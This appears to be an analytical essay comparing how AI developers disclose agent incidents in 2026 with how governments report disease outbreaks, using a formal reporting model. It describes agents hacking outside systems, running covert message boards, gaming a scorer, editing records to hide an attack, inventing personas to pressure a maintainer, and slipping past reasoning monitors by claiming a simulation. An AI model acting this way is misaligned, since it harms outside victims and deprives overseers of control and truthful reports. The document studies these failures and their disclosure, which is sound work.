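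The British government behaved very differently in 2007. On 3 August, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious disease of livestock, turned up on a farm near Pirbright in southern England. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health and a vaccine plant belonging to the company Merial shared a site nearby, and both worked with the virus. Only four days later, CIDRAP News' *Lab leak likely caused UK foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007) reported that a government agency had found a "strong probability" that the virus came from the site.

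Officials would have gained little by hiding the source. Sick cattle on a private farm are difficult to keep secret, and scientists did not believe the strain was circulating in nature, so people would have suspected the laboratories anyway. In the terms of the reporting rule, the penalty on suspicion was probably close to the penalty for reporting.

Pirbright is less reassuring about control. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, judged that the virus had most likely leaked from the site's drainage pipes. People had worried for several years that the pipes were old and needed replacing. The institute, Merial and the agriculture ministry, Defra, had discussed the problem at length, but nobody had provided the money. Defra licensed and inspected the site, and also funded about 65 percent of the institute's work. The Select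 Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* cites a government-commissioned review which found that an independent regulator would have made sure the drains worked. The committee wanted every shared site to have a clearly identified "controlling mind".

Two weeks after Merial regained the licence it had lost, a faulty valve let live virus into the drains again on 22 November. The Independent reported that the treatment system contained it this time. The people in charge at Pirbright could have stopped production at any time, but they had not done so before the first leak, and the second came soon after they restarted it.

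### Switching off an agent

OpenAI had a similar experience with its agents' message board. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them, and OpenAI erased the board when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July. By 8 July, three or four days after the old board went down, the agents had a new one, where they wrote messages in folder names instead of leaving notes in files.

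OpenAI says that the agents behind the second board ran on a model it had trained while the first board existed. Erasing the board removed the messages but did not change the model. In one training run that contributed to this model, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. This does not prove that the model learned to build message boards from the first one. The second group might have come up with the idea independently, as the agents that started the first board in May had no earlier board to learn from.

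The agents could do nothing in the test environment while the tests were off, so the episode does not show that the off switch failed. OpenAI did not understand what it needed to switch off, and it repaired one service and restarted the tests without retiring the model.

OpenAI also supplied every new participant, which no health ministry does in an epidemic. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many more agents joined the board after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. The attack on Hugging Face faded by the morning of 12 July, partly because many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. If OpenAI had stopped launching agents, the group would have shrunk as existing runs ended.

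But misbehaviour did spread from one agent to another while the tests ran. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active at the attack's height, more than 90 percent joined in soon after they found the board. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent had stopped because it had reasoned in writing that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead.

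The 90 percent figure exaggerates how contagious the behaviour was, because it covers only the agents that took part in the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Some agents read the board and declined to help. But the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and a test of a single agent would not have revealed what hundreds of them did together.

Misalignment might also spread after a model has passed its tests and gone into use. In a scenario Redwood Research describes, a model behaves well in testing, but one copy later adopts a harmful goal in a rare situation, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task. That copy then influences others through shared code, web pages or stored memory, or by tampering with the servers that run them. xAI's chatbot Grok provides a mild precedent. For a time, it often called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, which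 Redwood Research describes as a stray character trait that spread while the model was in use.

According to the post, the dangerous case, in which a model consistently works against its developer, is quite unlikely for current models because they are still poor at long-term planning and at hiding what they do. If it did happen, it would resemble influenza more than SARS, because the problem could spread before any test detected it. The developer could still shut down every copy, but restarting the same model with the same shared code and stored memory could bring the problem back.

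A shutdown also depends on the developer still controlling its own computers. That was no longer certain at OpenAI after its agents gained administrator control of one of its clusters in July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who doubted that agents had set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI or copied the model out of the company, but argued that the public evidence does not rule out either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote after the investigation that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden deployment of this kind within six months. If they did, the developer would have to find the copies before it could switch them off.

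### Recalling what is already out

How much a developer can recall depends on what has escaped. The owner of a stolen password can cancel it. The malicious software package that one of Anthropic's models published is harder to recall, because removing it from the public registry would not remove it from the 15 computers that had installed it. In July some of OpenAI's agents copied private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. Deleting that dataset would not delete any copies already downloaded. In all these cases the developer needs help from people outside the company, who can help only if they know what happened.

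A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are the hardest thing for a developer to recall. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. This was useful because, as far as anyone knows, no copies existed elsewhere. If thieves had copied the weights or OpenAI had published them, anyone with a copy and enough computing power could have run the model, and OpenAI could not have switched it off. OpenAI could have offered a safer version but could not have made people install it.

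A developer cannot recall model weights once they have been copied, just as China could not recall the travellers who carried SARS abroad in February 2003. But other places could contain SARS. According to an issue of WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*, every area except Taiwan that received cases after WHO's alerts either prevented further transmission or held it to a very small number of people. They succeeded largely because WHO had warned them. Infected travellers also stop spreading the virus once they recover or die, whereas copied weights can be kept indefinitely. The weights do no harm until somebody runs them, but the developer has less power to contain them than the world had to contain SARS.

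### One model and a kind of failure

A developer that has the only copy of a model controls that model, but the kind of failure the model displayed may still turn up in the developer's next model or in a competitor's.

OpenAI traced the July attack to four patterns of behaviour: the agents cheated to get a better score (reward hacking), kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The conditions behind the four patterns were fairly ordinary, and any company that gives capable agents impossible tasks and rewards them for results could see something similar.

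Two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. *Deviant Machines* mentions agents that, as early as March, probed public data providers for security flaws after ordinary attempts to retrieve data had failed. The evaluator METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote in a reply on X quoted by Platformer that no lab has a robust solution to these problems.

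In this respect, SARS was easier to control than AI failures are. Every case of SARS came from an earlier case, so the epidemic ended when health workers broke the last chain of transmission. When SARS returned in Beijing in 2004, the likely source was a virology institute that kept the virus, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*, and the outbreak ended after nine cases. An AI failure can appear without such a chain, because two companies that train their models in similar ways can produce the same failure without any contact between them.

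OpenAI expects that many outside models, including some that anyone can download, will "soon reach comparable capabilities". It gives no date, and the company has an interest in presenting the danger as industry-wide. But if the forecast is right, a developer that withdraws a dangerous model only gains some time before people can download one about as capable.

Two models with the same abilities won't necessarily misbehave in the same way. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. A competitor that trains its model better, or keeps such safeguards on, might avoid the failure. But people who download a model decide which safeguards to keep.

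### How OpenAI has used its control

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test but advised against doing so. After the attack became public, the company made much more use of its control. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it had wanted to take the time it needed to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported that the largest planned run of this training remained on hold while smaller ones continued. The company also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

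OpenAI says these measures caused significant costs and delays to its research, so they were substantive, but it is less clear how much safer they made the models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that it was difficult to tell whether the new measures were adequate when the company announced the pause, because OpenAI had not yet published its full technical account. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

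These pauses are evidence of how a developer acts under public scrutiny. The decision of 27 June is better evidence of how it acts without that scrutiny, although OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board its staff had found.

A developer can pause its own training but not its competitors'. In July, according to Platformer, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling on the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive.

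### Control in the reporting rule

Malani and Laxminarayan assume that a country cannot contain an outbreak without outside help. In a footnote, they consider a country that can. They expect the main dynamics to stay the same, except that this country would look for disease even if it did not intend to report any. A developer is in roughly the same position as this second country. Its control over the hazard lowers p₀, the chance of disaster without outside help, so outsiders have less to contribute.

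Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.10 without outside help and 0.08 with it. The other invented numbers are unchanged: the reporter's own loss in a disaster is 1,000, the worldwide loss is 10,000, the penalty for reporting is 250, the penalty on suspicion is 50, and the evidence is certain.

| | Outbreak | Failure that the developer mostly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without outside help | 0.5 | 0.10 |
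| Chance of disaster with outside help | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Reporter's gain from help | 300 | 20 |
| Net penalty for reporting | 200 | 200 |
| Choice under the rule | Report | Stay silent |
| Expected worldwide loss if the party stays silent instead of reporting | 3,000 | 200 |

Control over the hazard makes the developer more likely to stay silent, but it also makes silence far less harmful. By staying silent, the developer gives up a gain of only 20 and avoids a net penalty of 200. The developer would report only if the penalty for reporting fell from 250 to 70, whereas the country would still report at 350. With control, the world loses 200 from silence instead of 3,000. If the penalty is a real loss to the world, and not just business that moves to a competitor, a report would cause about as much loss as it prevented.

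Sverdlovsk fits this pattern. The disease doesn't spread between people, so other countries could have done little to help, and an admission would have exposed the Soviet Union to the charge that it had broken the treaty banning biological weapons. The rule would predict silence, and the silence did little harm abroad, though it may have led to deaths in the city. A developer's control over the hazard also weakens one of the better-supported remedies for silence. Laxminarayan and colleagues found that more countries reported meningitis once a report could bring them subsidised vaccine, but an offer of help is less attractive to a company that believes it has already fixed the problem.

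The rule depends on what the developer believes, and that belief may be wrong. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it took Artifactory offline, presumably because it thought the repairs were sufficient. A developer that puts the chances at 0.10 and 0.08 will stay silent even if they are really 0.5 and 0.2, and the world's loss from its silence will then be 3,000. If one in ten such developers makes this mistake, the average loss from silence rises from 200 to 480.

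The figure of 200 also covers only damage that the developer's own model might do. Switching that model off does not prevent the same failure at another company, which may not know to look for it.

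## Reading the evidence of misalignment

A developer has to identify a problem before it can warn other companies about it. A health ministry can identify a virus by sending samples to a laboratory, but a developer has to work out from long records of its agent's actions what was wrong with the model, or whether the fault lay somewhere else.

### How doctors confirm an outbreak

Health authorities use case definitions, written criteria that grade patients by how certain the diagnosis is. For SARS in the spring of 2003, a *suspected* case was someone with a high fever and a cough or trouble breathing who had recently been close to a SARS patient or in an affected area. If a chest X-ray also showed pneumonia, doctors counted the case as *probable*. Once scientists had found the virus and developed tests for it, laboratories could upgrade a probable case to *confirmed*.

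The lower grades let doctors act before they are certain. Isolating a suspected patient who turns out to have ordinary flu does little harm, but waiting for the laboratory result may let the infection spread to hospital staff. A laboratory test can settle the question later because the virus is distinct from the symptoms it causes. The test can find the virus in someone who is barely ill, or rule it out in someone whose severe pneumonia has another cause. Researchers can also measure how often the test is wrong by trying it on people whose infection they have established in some other way.

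AI developers could easily define a suspected case of misalignment. An agent that logs in with a password nobody gave it would qualify, and anyone could see the login in the record. But developers have nothing like the laboratory test that confirms a disease. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model does and what its developer would accept, and the same action can be unacceptable in one setting and part of the job in another. In some cybersecurity tests, for example, the model's task is to break into a computer. Researchers also lack a supply of naturally misaligned models on which to measure a test's errors. They can deliberately train a model to misbehave, but a fault that arises by accident may look different.

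The closest equivalent to a laboratory test is a set of tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Anthropic used them to study the incidents it had disclosed in July, in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The results gave weak evidence that one model, Mythos 5, sometimes wrote with more confidence than its internal state supported. But the tools can also produce explanations that have no basis in the model's activity, and Anthropic puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, much as if a doctor trusted a patient's account of an illness over a blood test.

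### What an agent did and why it did it

An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer has used means its developer would not accept, whatever its reasons, but the remedy depends on those reasons. If the agent attacked only because a faulty set-up led it to believe that every system within reach was fake, repairing the set-up removes the danger. If it would have attacked anyway, the model remains dangerous wherever it is used.

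Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that an agent that makes an ordinary mistake also needs different safeguards from one that recognises a harm and goes ahead. In one of their simulations, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional founder who was closing his company. It helped him hide from the investors a $35,000 payment to himself, and never wrote that it was covering up a fraud. In another run of the same scenario, the model noticed that the figures would mislead the investors and refused to send them. The model could therefore recognise the problem, but the record doesn't show whether it did so in the first run.

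*Deviant Machines* sorts incidents publicly documented between February and September 2026 into 16 rows. Each row has one rating for confidence that an AI agent performed the action and another for confidence in the stated reason.

| Confidence | That an AI agent did it | In the reason given |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 rows | 1 row |
| High for some incidents in the row, medium for others | 1 row | 0 rows |
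| Medium | 1 row | 7 rows |
| Low | 1 row | 8 rows |

Only one row has high confidence in the reason. It covers pricing agents that learned to keep prices high in economic experiments, where researchers controlled the conditions. No incident at a developer gets that rating. The ratings are judgements, and the standard for a high rating on the reason is strict, requiring a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. That accounts for part of the gap. A developer can often establish from its own logs that its model acted, but it needs an experiment to establish why.

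### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools.) Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models often wrote that what they found was part of the exercise. The company thought this conclusion was arguably reasonable. It also took some comfort that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

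By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. In September, Anthropic went further and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's statements about them.

The new reading came largely from an experiment with Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious software package. Anthropic's researchers took each piece of output the model had received during the incident and showed it, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of these pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could recognise a real system, but mostly did not while pursuing its task. Its answers also depended on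 who would read them. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the question came as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise.

Anthropic called the pattern biased reasoning. It also faulted the models for recklessness, because they were willing to keep going when they might do harm. The newest model's good behaviour was mostly luck. When the researchers replayed the moment when it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time.

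The main facts of the three July incidents were the same in both accounts, and only the explanation changed. The July explanation blamed a badly configured test, which was easier for Anthropic to admit to than bad behavior by the model. Anthropic attributes the error to its wish to disclose quickly, which is believable, as it published a week after starting its review. It later corrected the explanation even though the correction hurt it. But in July it had already promised to release the Mythos 5 record and was arranging an outside review by METR, so somebody else might well have made the correction if Anthropic had not.

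### The motive for attacking Hugging Face

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the organisations that examined the attack disagree about its purpose. The agents were taking a test in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret text as proof, which a scoring program checked. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face concluded that the agents appeared to have inferred that it hosted the solutions, and had tried to cheat by obtaining them.

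Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, read the agents' messages and reasoning and came to a different view. The agents seemed mainly to want to know how the scorer worked. They could already produce the correct texts without doing the tasks, but they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the texts, so they looked for a way to pass that check. OpenAI gave a similar account. It found that most of the agents already had the correct text, and it called the attack "a failed metagame".

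The two views lead to different precautions. If the agents were trying to get the solutions, a developer could store the solutions out of reach and expect the trouble to stop, but that would have changed little if the agents were trying to understand the scorer.

The second view has better support because it draws on what the agents wrote to one another. OpenAI's agreement is weaker support than it seems, since the outside investigation partly informed OpenAI's report. A wish for a passing score also does not fully explain the agents' behavior. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. Many also joined the attack after noting in writing that it was outside their assigned task.

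Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand extremely long records to read, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also altered some of the records.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem in late July. It gave seven models a simulated network to break into, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs involved.

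| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The counts make Mythos 5 look much worse than the other models, and it probably was, but its nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A single bad run may therefore have led to others.

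UK AISI could say within days who had done what. In August it said that its analysis presented "a mixed picture" of whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Some of the prompts were misconfigured and led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, which suggests that the set-up was at fault. But the agent behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions, which points to the model.

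The agent's actions also could not show whether it thought the attack was real. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Someone hiding a real attack would do that, but so would a player in an exercise who thought the maintainer was a character. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas".

### How much an alarm is worth

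This uncertainty lowers v, the predictive value of a warning sign in the reporting rule. The rule counts a hazard as real if outside help could reduce it, so a misconfigured test that the developer has already fixed would not qualify.

Three numbers determine the predictive value. The base rate, b, is the share of checked cases in which the hazard is real. The sensitivity, s, is the share of real hazards that the test catches. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases in which the test raises an alarm anyway. Then

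v = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 agent runs, of which 2 percent, or 200, contain a real hazard. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 80 percent, so it catches 160 of them. If the monitor also flags 10 percent of the 9,800 harmless runs, it raises 980 false alarms, and only 160 of its 1,140 alarms, about 14 percent, are real. If the false-positive rate were 0.5 percent instead, there would be 49 false alarms, and 160 of 209 alarms, about 77 percent, would be real.

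In the baseline example, outside help was worth 300 to a reporter certain of the hazard, and the net penalty for reporting was 200.

| False-positive rate | Predictive value | Expected gain from reporting | Net penalty | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 42 | 200 | Stay silent |
| 0.5% | 77% | 230 | 200 | Report |

The choice changes when the predictive value reaches two-thirds, which here requires a false-positive rate of about 0.8 percent or less. Catching more of the real hazards would hardly help, because at a false-positive rate of 10 percent, even a monitor that missed none of them would have a predictive value of only 17 percent.

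For everyone else, an alarm that is probably false can still be worth reporting. In the baseline example, outside help would save the world 3,000 if the alarm were true. With a 14 percent chance of that, the expected saving is about 420, or twice the net penalty.

The base rate of 2 percent is invented, and the true figure depends heavily on where a developer looks. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. A second scan found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as serious. So fewer than one in a million flagged records were part of an incident that serious. The first scan wasn't meant as a test for misalignment, but the results show why a developer that searches everywhere can't treat every flag as a warning.

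A developer can trust an alarm more when it has already had an incident and is looking for more of the same. With a base rate of 20 percent, the poorer monitor in the example has a predictive value of two-thirds, just enough for a report. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 percent of its runs at UK AISI. The conditions were unusual, but the result suggests that an alarm about a model with a known fault, raised in the kind of test that exposed the fault, deserves much more weight than the same alarm in a general search.

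A sensitivity of 80 percent also doesn't show which hazards the monitor misses. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitors treated the claim as true. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

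### Why better tests can lead to fewer reports

In the table above, a better monitor leads to a report because the penalties stay the same. Malani and Laxminarayan let the penalties change, and find that better tests lead countries to spend less on looking for disease and may also lead them to report less.

When a test is unreliable, trading partners react mildly to a report and stay wary of countries that have reported nothing. With a better test, a report almost certainly means an outbreak, so the penalty for reporting, S, rises. The absence of a report also becomes more reassuring, so the penalty for silence, R, falls. Both changes increase the net penalty for reporting, S − R.

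The reporter's expected gain also grows with v, so the outcome depends on whether the gain or the net penalty grows faster. If the predictive value rises from 77 to 95 percent, the expected gain rises from 230 to 285. If S also rises from 250 to 320 and R falls from 50 to 20, the net penalty (S − R) rises from 200 to 300. The penalty now exceeds the gain, so a country that reported with the worse test stays silent with the better one.

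Something similar could happen with AI. At present a developer can disclose an attack and blame the configuration of a test, and customers can't easily check whether that explanation is true. If there were a reliable test for misalignment, the developer might have to admit that the model itself was dangerous, and would probably lose more business. A developer with nothing to report would look safer than it does now.

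It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. Malani and Laxminarayan assume that trading partners know how good the test is. A developer that quietly improves its monitoring raises v without changing what outsiders think of a report or of silence, which makes it more willing to report. Customers may also not distinguish so finely between strong and weak evidence. If any report of an attack does the same damage, clearer evidence adds little to the penalty. Anthropic's September revision is weak evidence against the pessimistic prediction, because better evidence led the company to publish a worse account of its models. But it had already disclosed the incidents, and the rule concerns whether to disclose at all.

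### Misreadings of SARS

The contrast with disease is less sharp if one compares AI in 2026 with SARS in early 2003, before anyone had a test. That February, a leading Chinese laboratory attributed the new pneumonia to chlamydia, a type of bacterium. Malani and Laxminarayan note that other evidence in China pointed to a new coronavirus that month. But the government did not let WHO's teams into Guangdong until early April, and WHO's scientists could not establish the link to a coronavirus for themselves until mid-April.

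Doctors could identify suspected and probable cases without knowing the cause, and isolating patients worked whether it was a bacterium or a virus. A developer can likewise stop a test and warn the victim before knowing why its agent attacked. Anthropic disclosed its incidents while its explanation was still wrong, and UK AISI disclosed its own without an explanation.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a follow-up by UK AISI (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recommends something close to a suspected-case rule. It advises testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. This rule would have changed the emphasis of Anthropic's July account, which relied on what the models had written. It would also produce more false alarms, which someone would have to separate from real failures. A laboratory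 test eventually did this for SARS, but AI developers have to investigate each new kind of incident afresh.

### Replaying an incident

Developers can return a model to a chosen point in the record, change one detail, and let it continue, with simulated responses in place of real systems. A health ministry can't rerun an epidemic to see what would have happened if one hospital had been better prepared.

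Anthropic used such replays to investigate why its older model Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The original records could not show whether the model had failed to recognize that the company was real or had misjudged what it was permitted to do. In replays, the model acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed the rate (67 percent). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 percent, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero, which suggests that the fault was in how the model judged permission.

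At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, stronger evidence that the systems were real made it more likely to write that its target might be real. The share of replays in which it did so rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from using its original route.

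Momentum seems to have been part of the reason. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran similar replays for the UK incident, with clearer results. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked when they would say, if asked, that this would do harm. A false belief that the maintainer was simulated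 therefore can't fully explain the behaviour.

Replays can also help a developer check whether a later model has the same fault. Anthropic built a new simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in about 30 percent. The 30 percent figure may be too high, because the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. It may also be too low, because models often suspect they are being tested and may behave better when they do. The difference between the two figures is more trustworthy than either figure alone, though the newer models clearly still have the fault.

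In the reporting rule, a replay works like a second test on the same patient. The poorer monitor produces 160 real alarms and 980 false ones. If a replay had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the monitor's, it would confirm 128 of the real alarms and 98 of the false ones, which would raise the predictive value from 14 to 57 percent. A second such replay would raise it to 91 percent, above the two-thirds needed for a report. Actual replays would raise it less, because they start from the same record and can repeat the same mistakes.

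They also take time. Anthropic's revised explanation came 41 days after its first, and UK AISI's follow-up came 80 days after its incident report. A developer that insisted on knowing the cause before telling anyone could lose most of a window without meaning to hide anything.

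## What outsiders can see of a lab

Outsiders can shorten that wait if they notice the failure themselves. Many people can notice an outbreak. Patients know they are ill, and clinicians see when several people arrive with the same unusual symptoms. Travellers take the disease to countries whose doctors don't answer to the government that is keeping quiet. The doctor who took SARS to Hong Kong infected at least 16 people in one hotel, and hospitals in three other countries soon had patients of their own. In 2009 the median outbreak in WHO's records became public 19 days after it began, although several outbreaks in Africa took more than 150 days.

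Far fewer people can see a model that a developer uses only inside its lab. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly use their most capable models for their own research, with little outside oversight. A misaligned model used this way could distort safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or corrupt the training data of later models. All of this could happen without affecting any computer outside the company, so employees may be the only people able to see it.

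### How rumours affect the decision to report

*Informal surveillance* is detection by people outside the official channel, such as clinicians, journalists, victims or independent researchers. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, it takes the form of rumours. The country can't prevent a rumour, which reaches everyone after the country gets its test result but before it decides whether to report. If no report follows, trading partners cut back their trade further. This raises R, the penalty on suspicion, so the country loses more by staying silent.

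Consider the developer that mostly controls its own model. Its penalty for reporting, S, is 250, its penalty on suspicion is 50, and outside help is worth only 20 to it. It reports if

250 − R ≤ 20, which means R ≥ 230

This developer would admit a failure only if suspicion did it at least 92 percent as much damage as an admission would. The country in the baseline example, which gains 300 from help, would report an outbreak even if nobody suspected one. As a rough guide, suppose customers punish a suspected failure in proportion to how likely they think it is. They would then have to be 92 percent sure of the failure before the developer admitted it, and few rumours are that convincing.

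A rumour can also raise S, because a report that confirms what people had already heard makes trading partners surer of the outbreak. They then impose harsher sanctions, though WHO also sends more help. Suppose a rumour raises R to 230 and S to 300. The net penalty is then 70, so a developer that gains 20 from help still doesn't report. Malani and Laxminarayan therefore can't say whether better rumours lead to more reports overall. They do expect better rumours to discourage reporting less than better tests would, because a rumour of an outbreak raises R, while a better test lowers it. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2009) adds that informal surveillance can correct a false alarm.

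In the model, better outside detection could discourage reporting of failures that produce no rumour. As outsiders get better at detecting outbreaks, the absence of a rumour becomes more reassuring, so R falls for a country that nobody is talking about. If R fell from 50 to 10, the developer in the example would report only if S were 30 or less. S should fall too, because a report is less convincing without a rumour to support it, so the net effect is uncertain. But better detection on the public internet could make developers more open about failures that leave public traces and less open about those that don't.

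### How the 2026 incidents became known

According to The Decoder, Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face is a technology company with people who look for intruders, but the agency that runs Australia's Medicare statistics site learned of its break-in through an email from OpenAI. Unlike a patient with pneumonia, the owner of a website may not know that something is wrong.

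Other outsiders worked from traces that agents had left in public. Researchers at Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, and their collaborators searched the records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats and publishes many of the results. Agents had been using it to get round limits on their internet access. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempted hacks in May and June, against a university library in New Mexico, the data provider Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In each case the agents seem to have tried an attack after their normal requests for ordinary statistics failed.

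The same records probably contain an earlier sign. On 6 March an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then used a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. Anyone could have read that record in March, but Cable and colleagues published their finding on 23 September. They also found weaker evidence of similar activity from November 2025.

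A week later the researchers reported what they had found in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including one crude attempt to get past the site's filters. The researchers told the department 100 days after the requests, and it said it had seen no effect on its services.

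These traces show that something happened more reliably than they show who was responsible. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning "oai", which points to OpenAI. The researchers did not confidently attribute similar attempts on Canada's national archives to anyone. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page has a volunteer's post about searches of historical newspapers by an unknown model and operator, and another about MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs. A trace adds little to a developer's R if it doesn't identify that developer. The researchers also could not see the agents' reasoning, and they warn that the public records are incomplete, so they may have missed a successful attack.

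The German wiki left a fuller record. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes the recovery of about 18,000 posts, many from pages that the site's administrator had deleted. The administrator had therefore seen the posts in June, as a doctor might see an odd case of pneumonia, but the first public account linking the posts to OpenAI came in September.

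Von Arx and colleagues could also see who had visited the wiki. Internet addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The researchers infer from this that OpenAI had found the message board. If so, people at the company knew about it for more than ten weeks before the public did. That supports the employees who said that OpenAI had kept it quiet, though the visits don't show what executives understood.

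By 10 September, six independent investigations had found more than 10 further sites that OpenAI's agents had used, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), though what the agents did there did not amount to hacking. Volunteers did much of this searching, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A description of the first case helped them know what to look for, as a case definition helps doctors.

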